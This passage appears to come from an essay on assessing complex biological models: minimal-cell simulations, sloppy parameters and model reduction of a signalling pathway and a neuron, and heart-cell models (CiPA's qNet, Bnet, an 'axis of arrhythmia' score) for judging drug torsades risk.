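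Other modellers chose a simpler cell, JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in California reduced to 493 genes. *Fundamental Cell Behavior Emerges from Whole Cell Simulations of a Minimal Cell* compares it to the hydrogen atom, the simple case from which physicists worked up to larger atoms. The paper adds that, unlike the atom, the cell can't be described by a small set of equations, though a computer can simulate it.

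The modellers used an early version of their model to predict that restoring two deleted genes, which nobody had tried, would shorten the time between cell divisions by about 13%. JCVI reports that one of its scientists then restored the genes and the time fell from 120 to 105 minutes, or about 12%. This is better evidence for the model than agreement with data the modellers already had, but it is a single prediction.

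Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, extended the approach to space as well as time. Their simulated cell grows, copies its chromosome, separates the copies and divides, and the model predicts how the cell's contents will be divided between the daughter cells. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days of computing, and that the average simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one. The team had repeatedly refined the model against experiments, so this agreement partly results from fitting.

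Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, told Yates that the simulations can give the results of hundreds of experiments at once. Researchers still have to explain what they observe in those results. Parts of the cell also remain unknown. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment* notes that biologists do not know what about 15% of the protein-coding genes do in JCVI-syn3.0, a closely related minimal cell. Modellers can count the copies of these proteins but cannot simulate their unknown functions.

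The amount of computing each run needs also limits sampling. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses the average of 50 simulations from the new model. By the rule of three, an event that occurs in up to about 6% of simulated cells could be missing from all 50. The same study replaced the full model's account of DNA copying with a few fixed numbers. In the full model, the speed of copying depends on the supply of dNTPs at that moment. The study assumed that copying starts at 5 minutes and ends at 50, based on the full model's average behaviour, and set a constant speed of 100 base pairs per second, based on measurements in *Mycoplasma* bacteria. At that speed, two copying machines that each cover half of a chromosome of 543,000 base pairs need about 45 minutes, which matches the assumed start and end times.

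A simulation can also reproduce a real feature for the wrong reason. In JCVI-syn3A, the DNA spreads through the whole cell. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* criticises two earlier structural models that also had this feature. Their builders placed the ribosomes, which make proteins, according to measured positions and then fitted the chromosome into the remaining space. Because they had left out most of the cell's other proteins, the DNA was bound to fill the cell, so the models did not explain why it spreads out in the real one.

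### Checking the parts and checking the whole

The builders of a whole-cell model divide it into labelled submodels from the start, so an assessor can run the metabolism submodel alone, compare its reaction rates with measurements and trace an error to one enzyme, as happened with *lpdA*. Modellers can also improve one part without rebuilding the rest. *Assembly of macromolecular complexes in the whole cell model* (2026), for example, adds the assembly of 21 molecular machines to the existing model of JCVI-syn3A.

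But sound submodels can still combine into a cell that behaves unexpectedly. As *A biochemical network modeling of a whole-cell* points out, cellular processes share molecules such as ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, so each process affects the others. In the *M. genitalium* model, faster DNA copying offsets a late start because metabolism keeps producing dNTPs while the cell waits. An assessor who tested the preparation and copying submodels separately, with a fixed supply of dNTPs, would miss this effect and overestimate how much the cell cycle varies. Assessors also need to check the rule for dividing scarce supplies among the submodels, which is not part of any submodel.

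Coupling can also delay a failure. When Karr and colleagues deleted certain essential genes, the simulated cells grew almost normally at first because they still had proteins made before the deletion. In some cases, the proteins took more than one generation to fall to a lethal level, so an assessor who stopped the simulation after one division would have missed the failure.

The adder in the 6502 is easier to assess from its parts than the cell model is, because its one-bit circuits pass on only a carry. The cell's submodels exchange the counts of many kinds of molecules every second, and the changes they make become their inputs a second later. Nobody can check every combination of counts, and an assessor has to run the whole model to learn which combinations occur.

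## Reducing a signalling pathway and a neuron to a few quantities

When a model's parts interact too strongly to assess one by one, an assessor can sometimes use a reduced model instead. This works for many biochemical models because their output depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on most others, a property physicists call sloppiness.

### Parameters that hardly affect the output

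An enzyme reaction shows how two parameters can matter only in combination. An enzyme *E* binds a molecule *S* to form a complex *C*. The complex either falls apart again or releases the enzyme and a product *P*:

*E* + *S* ⇌ *C* → *E* + *P*.

Let *k*f be the rate constant for binding, *k*r the one for unbinding and *k*c the one for making the product. If binding and unbinding are much faster than the last step, they balance each other, and the product forms at the rate

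*k*c*E*₀[*S*] / (*K* + [*S*]), where *K* = *k*r/*k*f.

Square brackets denote concentrations, and *E*₀ is the total amount of enzyme. Suppose [*S*] is 1. If *k*f is 100 and *k*r is 50, then *K* is 0.5 and the reaction runs at two-thirds of its maximum rate. The rate is the same if *k*f is 1,000 and *k*r is 500, but if only *k*r doubles, *K* rises to 1 and the rate falls to half the maximum. Someone who measures only the product can therefore work out the ratio of the two constants but not the constants themselves.

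Modellers express this with a matrix of sensitivities. If a small rise in log *k*r changes the output by *s* per unit, an equal rise in log *k*f changes it by −*s*. The matrix has the rows (*s*², −*s*²) and (−*s*², *s*²). Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the output responds to one combination. The eigenvalue is 2*s*² for raising one constant while lowering the other by the same factor, and zero for raising both by the same factor. If binding is fast but not extremely fast, the second eigenvalue is small instead of zero.

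In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues did this calculation for 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. A combination of parameters can move a distance proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue before the output changes by a given amount. In those 16 models, the least important combination could therefore move over 1,000 times as far as the most important one.

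Modellers cannot simply delete the unimportant parameters, because most of the combinations mix many parameters. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the important and unimportant ones.

One of the 17 models describes how growth hormones affect a line of rat cells. Kevin Brown and colleagues had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet the model precisely predicted how the cells would respond with part of the pathway blocked. Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely someone would have to measure the parameters directly to predict the same response. Twenty-four parameters were relevant, and all 24 had to be measured to within 25% for a similarly useful prediction. If one important reaction rate was known only to within a 1,000-fold range, the prediction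 became useless, even with precise values for the other 23. The same was true of about 18 of the 24.

So a parameter can be very uncertain after a fit and still be important. The fit left each value uncertain but constrained how the values relate to one another, and changing one alone would break that relationship.

Modellers still rely on this result, sometimes too heavily. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, which describes iron in yeast cells, cites the 17 models as cases where fitting gave precise and valid predictions. But Gutenkunst and colleagues examined the precision of predictions only in Brown's model. For the others, they calculated sensitivities and how uncertain the parameters would be after an idealised fit. Most of those models had never been systematically fitted to data.

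### Removing one parameter at a time

Sloppiness suggests that a smaller model could do the same job, but a modeller still has to find it. Transtrum and Qiu (2016), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, do this with the manifold boundary approximation method. The modeller first chooses which outputs to preserve (the quantities of interest) and how much error to tolerate in each.

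Each setting of the parameters produces a set of outputs, which can be pictured as a point in space. Together these points form a shape called the model manifold. For the enzyme reaction with three adjustable constants, the shape is a solid that is long in one direction, narrower in another and very thin in the third. Simpler models, in which one or more constants have become zero or infinite, lie on its surface. The method moves through the shape in its thinnest direction until it reaches the surface, as follows.

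1. Calculate how sensitive the quantities of interest are to each parameter, measured on a logarithmic scale. If *y*ₘ is one of these quantities and *σ*ₘ its tolerance, the entry of the matrix for parameters *i* and *j* is the sum over *m* of (∂*y*ₘ/∂*θ*ᵢ)(∂*y*ₘ/∂*θ*ⱼ)/*σ*ₘ². The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the least important direction.
2. Move the parameters in that direction along a geodesic, the straightest available path on the manifold, until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero. By then one or more parameters are usually heading for zero or infinity.
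3. Take that limit in the equations, which leaves a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Refit the remaining parameters so that the smaller model matches the original's outputs as closely as possible.

The modeller repeats these steps until removing another parameter would cause too much error.

In the enzyme example, the least important direction at the start involved all three constants and matched no recognisable simplification. Further along the path, *k*f and *k*r grew towards infinity together while *k*c stayed finite. Taking that limit replaces *k*f and *k*r with their ratio *K* and produces the rate formula given above. Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten derived this formula, now called the Michaelis–Menten equation, in 1913 by assuming that binding and unbinding were in balance, an assumption that Transtrum and Qiu's method found by calculation.

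The reduced model depends on the starting values of the constants. From other values, the path led to a model in which *k*r is zero and the enzyme never releases *S* without converting it. Some limits also make sense only if several parameters change together. In a version of the problem where *E*₀ could vary too, *k*c went to infinity while *E*₀ went to zero. An infinite *k*c alone would make the reaction too fast, and a zero *E*₀ alone would stop it, but their product *k*c*E*₀, which is the reaction's maximum rate, stays finite.

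### From 48 parameters to one ratio

Transtrum and Qiu applied the method to Brown's 48-parameter model. In these cells, two hormones, EGF and NGF, each start a signal that passes along a chain of proteins to ERK. EGF makes ERK's activity rise and then fall back, which biologists call adaptation. NGF keeps the activity high. This difference helps determine what type of cell develops.

The number of parameters that survived depended on which outputs the reduced model had to reproduce.

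| What the reduced model had to reproduce | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| Activity of every protein in the model | 18 |
| Activity of the proteins measured in the original experiments | 12 |
| ERK's response to EGF and to NGF | 6 |
| ERK's response to EGF only | 4 |
| The general shape of ERK's response to EGF | 2 |

The two-parameter model is short enough to read:

d[ERK]/d*t* = *θ*₁[EGF] − *P*[ERK]

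d*P*/d*t* = *θ*₂[ERK].

Here *P* is the rescaled activity of P90/Rsk, a protein that ERK switches on and that suppresses the signal to ERK. EGF raises ERK's activity at a rate set by *θ*₁. As ERK becomes active, *P* builds up at a rate set by *θ*₂ and lowers ERK's activity again, which forms a negative feedback loop. With a suitable unit of time, only the ratio *τ* = *θ*₁/*θ*₂ remains, which for this model is 1.558/0.977, or about 1.6. A larger *τ* means the feedback is slower relative to the initial response, so ERK's activity reaches a higher peak and takes longer to fall.

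Both parameters are formulas in the original 48 parameters. *θ*₂ combines the rate at which ERK activates P90/Rsk, the rate at which P90/Rsk switches off an earlier protein in the chain, and the amount of P90/Rsk in the cell. *θ*₁ similarly combines rates and amounts for the steps from EGF to ERK. The enzyme PP2A switches off two proteins in those steps, so its amount appears squared in the denominator of *θ*₁. Doubling PP2A should therefore cut *θ*₁ and *τ* to a quarter of their values. An assessor can work this out by hand and then check it by running the full model.

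Transtrum and Qiu also reduced two simple networks of three components, each with 12 parameters. One had a negative feedback loop. In the other, the input switched on both the output and something that suppressed it. Each network shrank to four parameters, and for the chosen response their outputs were statistically indistinguishable, so a modeller with only the response curve could not have told which mechanism produced it. The EGF reduction identifies the feedback loop because it starts from a model whose wiring is already known.

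### Why some accurate reductions are hard to interpret

Older reductions often rely on differences in speed. Protein complexes form within seconds, whereas changes in gene activity can take hours or days. A modeller interested in the slow changes can assume that the fast reactions have settled and replace their differential equations with algebraic ones.

*Reduction of dynamical biochemical reactions networks in computational biology* (Radulescu, Gorban and colleagues, 2012) gives rules for simplifying a network whose reactions all run at very different speeds. For example, if a molecule can change into several others, the modeller keeps only the fastest of these reactions. This rule fails when molecules circulate in a loop with a slow leak, because it removes the leak. If 0.1% of the molecules leak out each hour, the loss is negligible over one hour, but after 1,000 hours only about 37%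 of them are left. A model without the leak would still contain all of them. Radulescu and colleagues avoid this error by treating the loop as one pool and keeping the leak.

Combining variables into pools is called lumping. Sunnåker, Cedersund and Jirstrand (2011), in *A method for zooming of nonlinear models of biochemical systems*, illustrate it with a molecule *A* that quickly binds to an enzyme *B* and forms a complex *C*. They replace *A* and *C* with their sum, *L* = *A* + *C*, which is the total amount of the molecule, free or bound. They can also recover the original quantities:

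*A* ≈ *L* × *K*/(*B* + *K*) and *C* ≈ *L* × *B*/(*B* + *K*),

where *K* is again the ratio of the unbinding rate to the binding rate. A biologist can say what *L* is and, if the reduced model predicts something odd, find out what happened to *A* and *C*.

Engineers often use balanced truncation, which forms weighted mixtures of the model's variables. It ranks the mixtures by how strongly the inputs can change them and how strongly they affect the outputs, then discards the lowest-ranked ones. This preserves the relation between input and output very well, because that is the only criterion for selecting the mixtures. But a remaining variable might be 0.7 times the concentration of one protein, minus 0.4 times another, plus small amounts of thirty more. No molecule in the cell corresponds to it, and a biologist cannot tell from the reduced model how a mutation would affect it. For this reason,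 Sunnåker and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for systems biology.

Voit (2026), in *Format-Preserving Reduction of Canonical Nonlinear Models*, similarly complains that reduction methods in general often produce parameters that do not match those of the original model. That seems too harsh for the EGF example, where every surviving parameter has a formula in terms of the original ones. Voit objects more specifically that the manifold method explains only the mechanism behind a given set of data. Transtrum and Qiu partly accept this. They argue that measuring at slightly different times usually leads to the same reduced model, but their own table shows that the results change greatly with the choice of molecules and hormones.

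### Three features of a neuron's input

A nerve cell in the cortex receives thousands of signals per second through contacts called synapses, and responds with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) simplified detailed simulations of one type of cell in the part of a rat's brain that responds to its whiskers. The detailed simulations have thousands of parameters, which describe the shape of the cell's branches and the electrical properties of each section. They built seven of these detailed models from five real cells, placed each at 81 positions in a simulated region of cortex, and ran 1,000 trials for each of nine whiskers at every position.

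They did not assume in advance what the cell computes. They sorted the active synapses by distance from the cell body, in steps of 50 micrometres, and by how recently they had been active, in steps of one millisecond. They also separated excitatory synapses, which encourage spikes, from inhibitory ones. A computer then searched for the weights that best predicted whether the cell would spike at a given moment:

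weighted input = sum of (number of active synapses) × (distance weight) × (timing weight).

Inhibitory synapses had negative weights. The weights shrank with distance from the cell body, to about zero at 500 micrometres. Excitatory signals had the most influence about 4 milliseconds after they arrived, and inhibitory signals about 9 milliseconds after.

Most of the remaining errors occurred when the cell had just spiked and could not easily spike again, so Bast and colleagues added a penalty for recent spikes. The reduced model thus uses three features: where the active synapses are, when they were active and how recently the cell spiked.

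The score is the probability that a randomly chosen moment with a spike gets a higher value than one without. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The weighted input alone scored 0.949, and adding the penalty raised this to 0.990. Replacing the gradually declining distance weights with a plain cut-off at 500 micrometres lowered the score to 0.955. Adding information about which type of cell sent each signal did not improve the prediction.

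For the best of the seven cell models, the reduced model correctly predicted whether the cell would spike within 25 milliseconds of a whisker's movement in 96.7% of trials, which is the source of the reported 97% accuracy. The average across the seven was 90.9% and the lowest was 85.0%. These figures measure agreement with the detailed simulation, not with a living cell. Compared with recordings from rats, the reduced models matched the spread of response probabilities for each whisker reasonably well, and the average responses across whiskers had a correlation of 0.77.

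The simplification made the cell's behaviour easier to explain. Bast and colleagues could swap one factor at a time and see how much the responses to the nine whiskers changed. Moving a cell to a different position, and so changing its input, had a larger effect than changing its shape or electrical properties.

However, the weights do not correspond to single physical mechanisms. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from every synapse in a detailed model and repeated the reduction, they got different weights. Distant synapses had less influence, and the cell combined signals over a shorter period. A reduced model fitted to the normal cell therefore could not predict the effect of a drug that blocks these receptors, even though the detailed model could simulate it.

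These results apply to anaesthetised rats when experimenters move one whisker at a time. In awake rats, these cells more often fire bursts of several spikes, which the reduced models cannot reproduce. Bast and colleagues expect other conditions to need different reductions with more features. They point to earlier work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a seven-layer neural network to imitate a single detailed neuron over a wide range of inputs. Bast and colleagues got a simpler description by covering a narrower range of inputs.

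### Whether a reduced model can support a safety claim

A reduction preserves the behaviour that the modeller chose to preserve. Suppose the safety claim is that a drug will not leave ERK active for a long time. The four-parameter model accurately reproduces the response to EGF, but NGF is the hormone that causes long-lasting activity. Two parameters in the six-parameter model describe a branch of the pathway that only NGF activates, and they disappear when the modeller considers EGF alone. Someone could therefore test the four-parameter model on every dose of EGF and find no problem, without learning anything about the response to NGF.

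An accuracy score can hide a similar loss. Bast and colleagues counted a trial as correct if both models produced at least one spike or neither did, so a reduced model that predicted one spike when the detailed cell fired a burst was counted as correct. They checked the number of spikes separately and found that the reduced models estimated it poorly. The 96.7% accuracy would therefore be irrelevant to a claim about bursts.

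Even when the score measures the right event, rare failures barely affect it. The best reduced model is wrong in 3.3% of trials, 330 times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

The enzyme and neuron reductions were tested close to the conditions they were built for. Eriksson, Andersson and colleagues (2011), in *Decoding complex biological networks*, tested a simplified model of cell division further from its original conditions. The simplified model replaces smooth changes in the full model with sudden switches and a time delay. Eriksson and colleagues changed each of the full model's 47 parameters by ten different amounts, up to a factor of ten in either direction, and worked out the corresponding changes to the simplified model.

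With the smallest parameter changes, a factor of about 1.6, the cell kept dividing regularly in both models. Larger changes to 12 of the parameters disrupted regular division in the original model, but the simplified model showed no disruption for four of those 12. For the parameter with the most failures, six of the ten changes disrupted division in the original, but only one did in the simplified model. An assessor who had checked only the small changes would have missed these errors.

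White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, explain why any simplified model can fail under new conditions. Different experiments depend on different mechanisms, so a detail the modeller could safely leave out for one experiment can matter in the next. The resulting error is systematic, and more data from the first kind of experiment will not reveal it.

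Before reducing the model, the assessor should therefore use the safety claim to choose the quantities of interest, such as ERK's activity over time or the linear risk score from a heart-cell model. The tolerances matter too, because the reduction can remove a dangerous change that is smaller than the tolerance. The assessor still needs the full model to check the result at the edges of the range the claim covers.

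Computing demands also limit the manifold method. Transtrum and Qiu estimate that it could handle several hundred parameters, and they have not applied it to models that include chance events. The whole-cell model of *M. genitalium* has more parameters than that and includes many chance events. When the method can reduce a model, an assessor can search the reduced version for conditions that look dangerous, then run the full model under those conditions. The search can find only dangers that the reduced model can still produce, so an assessor worried about bursts has to search the detailed neuron model or build another reduction that includes them.

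## A heart-cell model used to judge drug safety

Regulators and drug companies use models of a heart cell to judge whether a medicine, at the doses patients take, will cause torsades de pointes. This rare disturbance of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, can cause sudden death. Numerous drugs left the market in the 1990s and early 2000s because they caused it (Mistry, 2018, *Complex versus simple models*).

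Most of these drugs block hERG, a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells. International guidelines therefore require companies to measure hERG block in living cells before they test a drug on people. This screening effectively ended the approval of drugs that cause torsades, according to *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* (Derakhchan, Rockley and colleagues, 2026). But it also flags low-risk drugs such as verapamil, which offsets its hERG block by also blocking a calcium channel. A company that looks only at hERG may therefore abandon a useful medicine.

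### How a blocked channel can disturb the heartbeat

A heart cell at rest has a voltage below −70 millivolts across its membrane. *Computational modeling of cardiac electrophysiology and arrhythmogenesis* (Trayanova, Lyon and colleagues, 2023) explains that a beat starts when sodium flows in and drives the voltage up. Calcium then flows in, which triggers the cell's contraction and helps keep the voltage high for a while. Potassium flowing out brings the voltage back down. If the outward flow is too weak, the cell recovers too slowly, and its voltage may rise again before the beat is over. This second rise, called an early afterdepolarisation, can set off extra beats in the surrounding tissue.

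The O'Hara–Rudy model, published in 2011, simulates this process in a human ventricular cell. In outline, the voltage *V* changes according to

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −(sum of all currents through the membrane),

where *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The hERG current, for instance, is a conductance *G* multiplied by the share of channels that are open and by a driving force that depends on *V*. Mistry puts the size of such models at tens of differential equations and hundreds of parameters.

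To simulate a drug, a modeller multiplies each conductance by the fraction *δ* that the drug leaves working. Laboratories measure the concentration that halves a current, called the IC50. At concentration *c*, the simplest formula is

*δ* = IC50 / (IC50 + *c*).

The model is fully specified, and anyone can download a version of it from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the effect of blocking several channels at once is hard to see from the equations, because the voltage controls how the channels open and the currents through them change the voltage. Torsades also occurs in tissue made of many cells, so a single simulated cell cannot have it. The assessor therefore needs a quantity that can be computed from the cell model and that tracks the risk in patients.

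### The CiPA score and its test on 28 drugs

In 2013, regulators, companies and academic researchers proposed the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay, or CiPA, to judge drugs by their effects on several channels together. Laboratories measure how a drug affects each channel, and a cell model calculates the combined effect. Researchers then check for effects the model misses, using tests on human heart cells grown from stem cells and heart recordings from the first trials in people.

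A panel of specialists sorted 28 known drugs into high, intermediate and low risk. The modellers could use 12 to develop the method and had to keep the other 16 for testing. They adapted the O'Hara–Rudy model to track how a drug binds to hERG over time, then looked for an output that separated the 12 training drugs by risk.

The researchers chose to score drugs by qNet, the net electric charge that six currents carry across the membrane during one beat. Outward currents count as positive and inward ones as negative, so a low qNet means the currents that end the beat barely outweigh those that prolong it. The final score is the average qNet at one to four times the highest concentration of free drug in patients' blood. A drug scoring below 57.9 nanocoulombs per microfarad counts as high risk, and one scoring above 68.9 counts as low risk.

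*Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder et al., 2018) reports the test on the other 16 drugs. The CiPA team fixed the model, the score, the cut-offs and the standards for success before anyone collected the validation measurements. The test used two sets of channel data. For the first, technicians measured every current by hand. The second combined the same hand-measured hERG data with automated measurements of the remaining currents.

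They measured ranking with the same score as Bast and colleagues, the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a riskier drug ranks above a safer one. For separating low-risk drugs from the rest, the AUC was 0.89 on the manual data and 0.98 on the mixed data. The 5 low-risk and 11 riskier drugs form 55 pairs, so about 49 pairs were ranked correctly on the manual data and about 54 on the mixed data. For separating high-risk drugs from the rest, the AUC was 1 on the manual data and 0.94 on the mixed data.

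Placing drugs in the right class was harder. Parikh, Di Achille and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation with the manual data in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Ventricular Myocyte Model-Derived Metrics for Proarrhythmic Risk Assessment*. qNet correctly classified all 12 training drugs and 12 of the 16 validation drugs, but they had refitted the cut-offs using all 28 drugs.

This was a stricter test than most models in the field had faced, but 16 drugs is a small sample. Li and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.95 for the AUC of 0.89. They calculated it by varying the scores of the same 16 drugs within the uncertainty of the laboratory measurements, so the interval does not cover uncertainty about how the score would do on other drugs.

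Some of the errors seem to come from the measurements rather than the cell model. The model overestimated the risk of metoprolol, a low-risk drug, with the manual data but not with the mixed data. It classified disopyramide and domperidone correctly with the manual data but incorrectly with the mixed data. In each case, the two datasets gave different values for how strongly the drug blocked a current other than hERG. The differences were also systematic, with 25 of the 28 drugs appearing to block the late sodium current less strongly in the manual data. An assessor who knows every parameter of the cell model can still get the wrong answer if the data describing the drug are wrong.

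### Whether a simple sum does as well

Mistry asked whether anyone needs the large model for this task. He proposed adding up the blocked percentages of the currents that end the beat and subtracting those of the currents that he classed as prolonging it:

Bnet = (sum of blocks that delay recovery) − (sum of blocks that speed it up).

A drug that blocks 50% of the hERG current, 40% of the calcium current and 10% of the late sodium current has a Bnet of zero, which can be calculated without simulating a heartbeat.

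He compared Bnet with the O'Hara–Rudy model and with an older heart-cell model by Kirsten ten Tusscher and Alexander Panfilov. He used three published sets of channel measurements, from studies led by Gary Mirams, James Kramer and William Crumb. For each drug in turn, he fitted a classifier to the other drugs and predicted the label of the one left out. The labels came from CredibleMeds, a database of drugs that affect the heart's rhythm. A drug counted as positive if it had a known risk of torsades or a known tendency to prolong the heart's recovery.

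| Measurements | Bnet | O'Hara–Rudy | Ten Tusscher–Panfilov | hERG block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirams, three channels | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Kramer, three channels | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Crumb, three channels | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Crumb, seven channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 | – |

(The numbers are AUCs. The Ten Tusscher–Panfilov model used six of the seven channels because it has no late sodium current.)

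Bnet did best in every row. It also improved from 0.71 to 0.82 when it used seven channels instead of three, while the O'Hara–Rudy model hardly improved. Mistry suggests this is because a detailed model can have structural errors, and more detail creates more places for them.

The comparison is weaker evidence against CiPA than it appears, because Mistry did not test qNet. He used the length of the simulated beat as the large models' output, which is a weaker predictor. In tests by Parikh and colleagues, it placed only 18 of the 28 CiPA drugs in the right class, compared with 24 for qNet. The collections were also small, as Mistry acknowledges, and the drugs in the seven-channel data mainly affected only three channels. But his result shows that modellers cannot assume a detailed simulation adds predictive power and have to test it against a simple alternative.

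### Drug binding and the reason for the tie

The CiPA researchers replied that Bnet leaves out how drugs bind. Some drugs become trapped inside the hERG channel, so two drugs with the same IC50, the ordinary measure of block, can pose different risks. The CiPA version of the cell model includes parameters for how fast a drug leaves the channel and how readily it becomes trapped.

Li and colleagues found that scores calculated from IC50s alone, including Bnet, did worse than qNet on the 28 drugs. But qNet also did worse when they gave the cell model plain IC50s for hERG. So part of qNet's advantage came from better information about the drug, which a simpler score might also use.

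*Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric in Discerning Torsades De Pointes* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2019) compared the qNet score with Bnet on all 28 drugs. The comparison included dynamic Bnet, in which Mistry had replaced the ordinary hERG measurement with one that accounts for binding.

| Task | qNet score | Bnet | Dynamic Bnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating low risk from the rest | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.994 |
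| Separating high risk from the rest | 0.990 | 0.844 | 0.925 |

The 28 drugs include nine low-risk ones, which makes 171 pairs for the first task. The gap between 0.956 and 0.959 amounts to half a pair, which is how a tie is counted. The gap on the second task is much larger, with Bnet ranking about 135 of 160 pairs correctly and qNet about 158. Dynamic Bnet recovered roughly half of that difference, which supports the CiPA researchers' point that binding matters, but also suggests that a simple sum can use much of the binding information.

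For this comparison, Han and colleagues could not find ordinary hERG measurements for the 16 validation drugs in the CiPA report, so they gathered them from older studies done at different temperatures and in different cell types. The value for ibutilide came from frog egg cells. The mixed measurements probably hurt Bnet. But Han and colleagues calculated Bnet at five times the usual concentration, which they chose after trying three concentrations on the same drugs, and that choice probably helped it.

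Parikh and colleagues offer a reason why such different methods so often perform equally well. They invented 10,000 virtual drugs, each with its own mixture of channel blocks, and ran them through the CiPA cell model. A weighted sum of the nine numbers describing each drug accounted for 97% of the variance in qNet. The model has many equations, but it responds to these inputs almost like a simple sum, so a well-chosen sum can nearly replace it.

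The remaining 3% may still matter for drugs near a cut-off. The weights also depend on which drugs the assessor considers. Across the full range of virtual drugs, the binding parameters barely affected qNet. But when Parikh and colleagues generated virtual drugs that resembled the 28 real ones, trapping became the second most important factor in separating high from intermediate risk. Ordinary Bnet did badly at separating these two categories.

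The same analysis weakens the usual explanation of why qNet works. Its developers proposed it as a stand-in for a cell's tendency to produce early afterdepolarisations. Parikh and colleagues measured that tendency directly, by finding how much extra hERG block each simulated cell needed before an afterdepolarisation appeared. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92, but the direct one classified only 21 of the 28 drugs correctly. Block of the late sodium current strongly affected qNet but hardly affected the direct measure. qNet correctly classified ranolazine, a low-risk drug that blocks both hERG and the late sodium current, but the direct measure did not.

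qNet predicts risk better than the mechanism it is supposed to represent. Parikh and colleagues suggest that qNet may capture differences in recovery time across the heart wall, which late sodium block reduces, or that the model may reproduce afterdepolarisations inaccurately. The explanation remains unsettled, so qNet's accuracy is better established than the reason for it.

### A risk score from 100,000 cells without drugs

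Mistry used general knowledge of the currents to choose the terms of his sum. In *Assessing drug safety by identifying the axis of arrhythmia in cardiomyocyte electrophysiology*, Heitmann, Vandenberg and Hill (2023) derived the weights of a simple score from the large model.

The researchers simulated 100,000 drug-free heart cells with a variant of the O'Hara–Rudy model, randomly varying four conductances from about one-twentieth to 20 times their normal values. These conductances control the calcium current, the hERG current, the late sodium current and a slower potassium current called IKs. The researchers let each cell beat at least 1,000 times to settle, then examined four beats and recorded whether any contained an early afterdepolarisation.

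They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of an afterdepolarisation from the logarithms of the four conductances:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −6.416 + 2.509 *X*CaL − 2.471 *X*Kr + 0.847 *X*NaL − 1.724 *X*Ks.

Each *X* is the logarithm of a conductance relative to its normal value: *X*CaL for calcium, *X*Kr for hERG, *X*NaL for late sodium and *X*Ks for IKs. The signs match the physiology, since more calcium or late sodium current makes an afterdepolarisation more likely and more potassium current makes it less likely.

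Setting *p* to one half gives a flat boundary between mostly safe and mostly dangerous cells. The shortest way across it is at right angles, in the direction of the four coefficients, **B** = (2.509, −2.471, 0.847, −1.724), which Heitmann and colleagues call the axis of arrhythmia. The length of **B** is 4.01, so the normal cell lies 6.416/4.01, or 1.60 units, from the boundary.

The logarithms make it possible to add a drug afterwards. A drug multiplies a conductance by *δ*, and ln(*δG*) = ln *δ* + ln *G*, so the drug shifts every cell by the same amount in the same direction, whatever conductances the cell started with. If **A** lists the four values of ln *δ*, the drug's risk score is the part of this shift that points along the axis:

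risk = **A**·**B** / 4.01.

For example, ajmaline and linezolid both block hERG. Ajmaline, which treats irregular heart rhythms, has a known risk of torsades, while linezolid, an antibiotic, has no evidence of that risk. The calculation below uses 25 times the therapeutic dose of each drug. Heitmann and colleagues had no measurements of either drug's effect on the late sodium current or IKs and assumed that neither current changed, so those two terms are zero.

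| Step | Ajmaline | Linezolid |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium current left, *δ* | 0.654 | 0.067 |
| hERG current left, *δ* | 0.0986 | 0.437 |
| Calcium term, 2.509 × ln *δ* | −1.065 | −6.782 |
| hERG term, −2.471 × ln *δ* | +5.725 | +2.046 |
| Sum | +4.66 | −4.74 |
| Risk score, sum divided by 4.01 | +1.16 | −1.18 |

Ajmaline moves every cell 1.16 units towards the boundary, almost three-quarters of a normal cell's distance from it, while linezolid moves every cell away from the boundary.

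The coefficients for calcium and hERG are nearly equal and opposite, so for a drug that affects only these two currents, the score is close to 0.62 times the logarithm of the remaining calcium current divided by the remaining hERG current. A drug that halves both currents scores almost exactly zero. A pharmacologist can see this without a computer, which is the kind of qualitative prediction that de Regt asks of an intelligible theory. Kramer's group had reached a similar formula by fitting drug data directly. Their best model used only the difference between the logarithms of the two IC50s and classified 90.9% of 55 drugs correctly. Heitmann and colleagues add a reason for the formula, because their weights come from simulated cells rather than the drugs' records.

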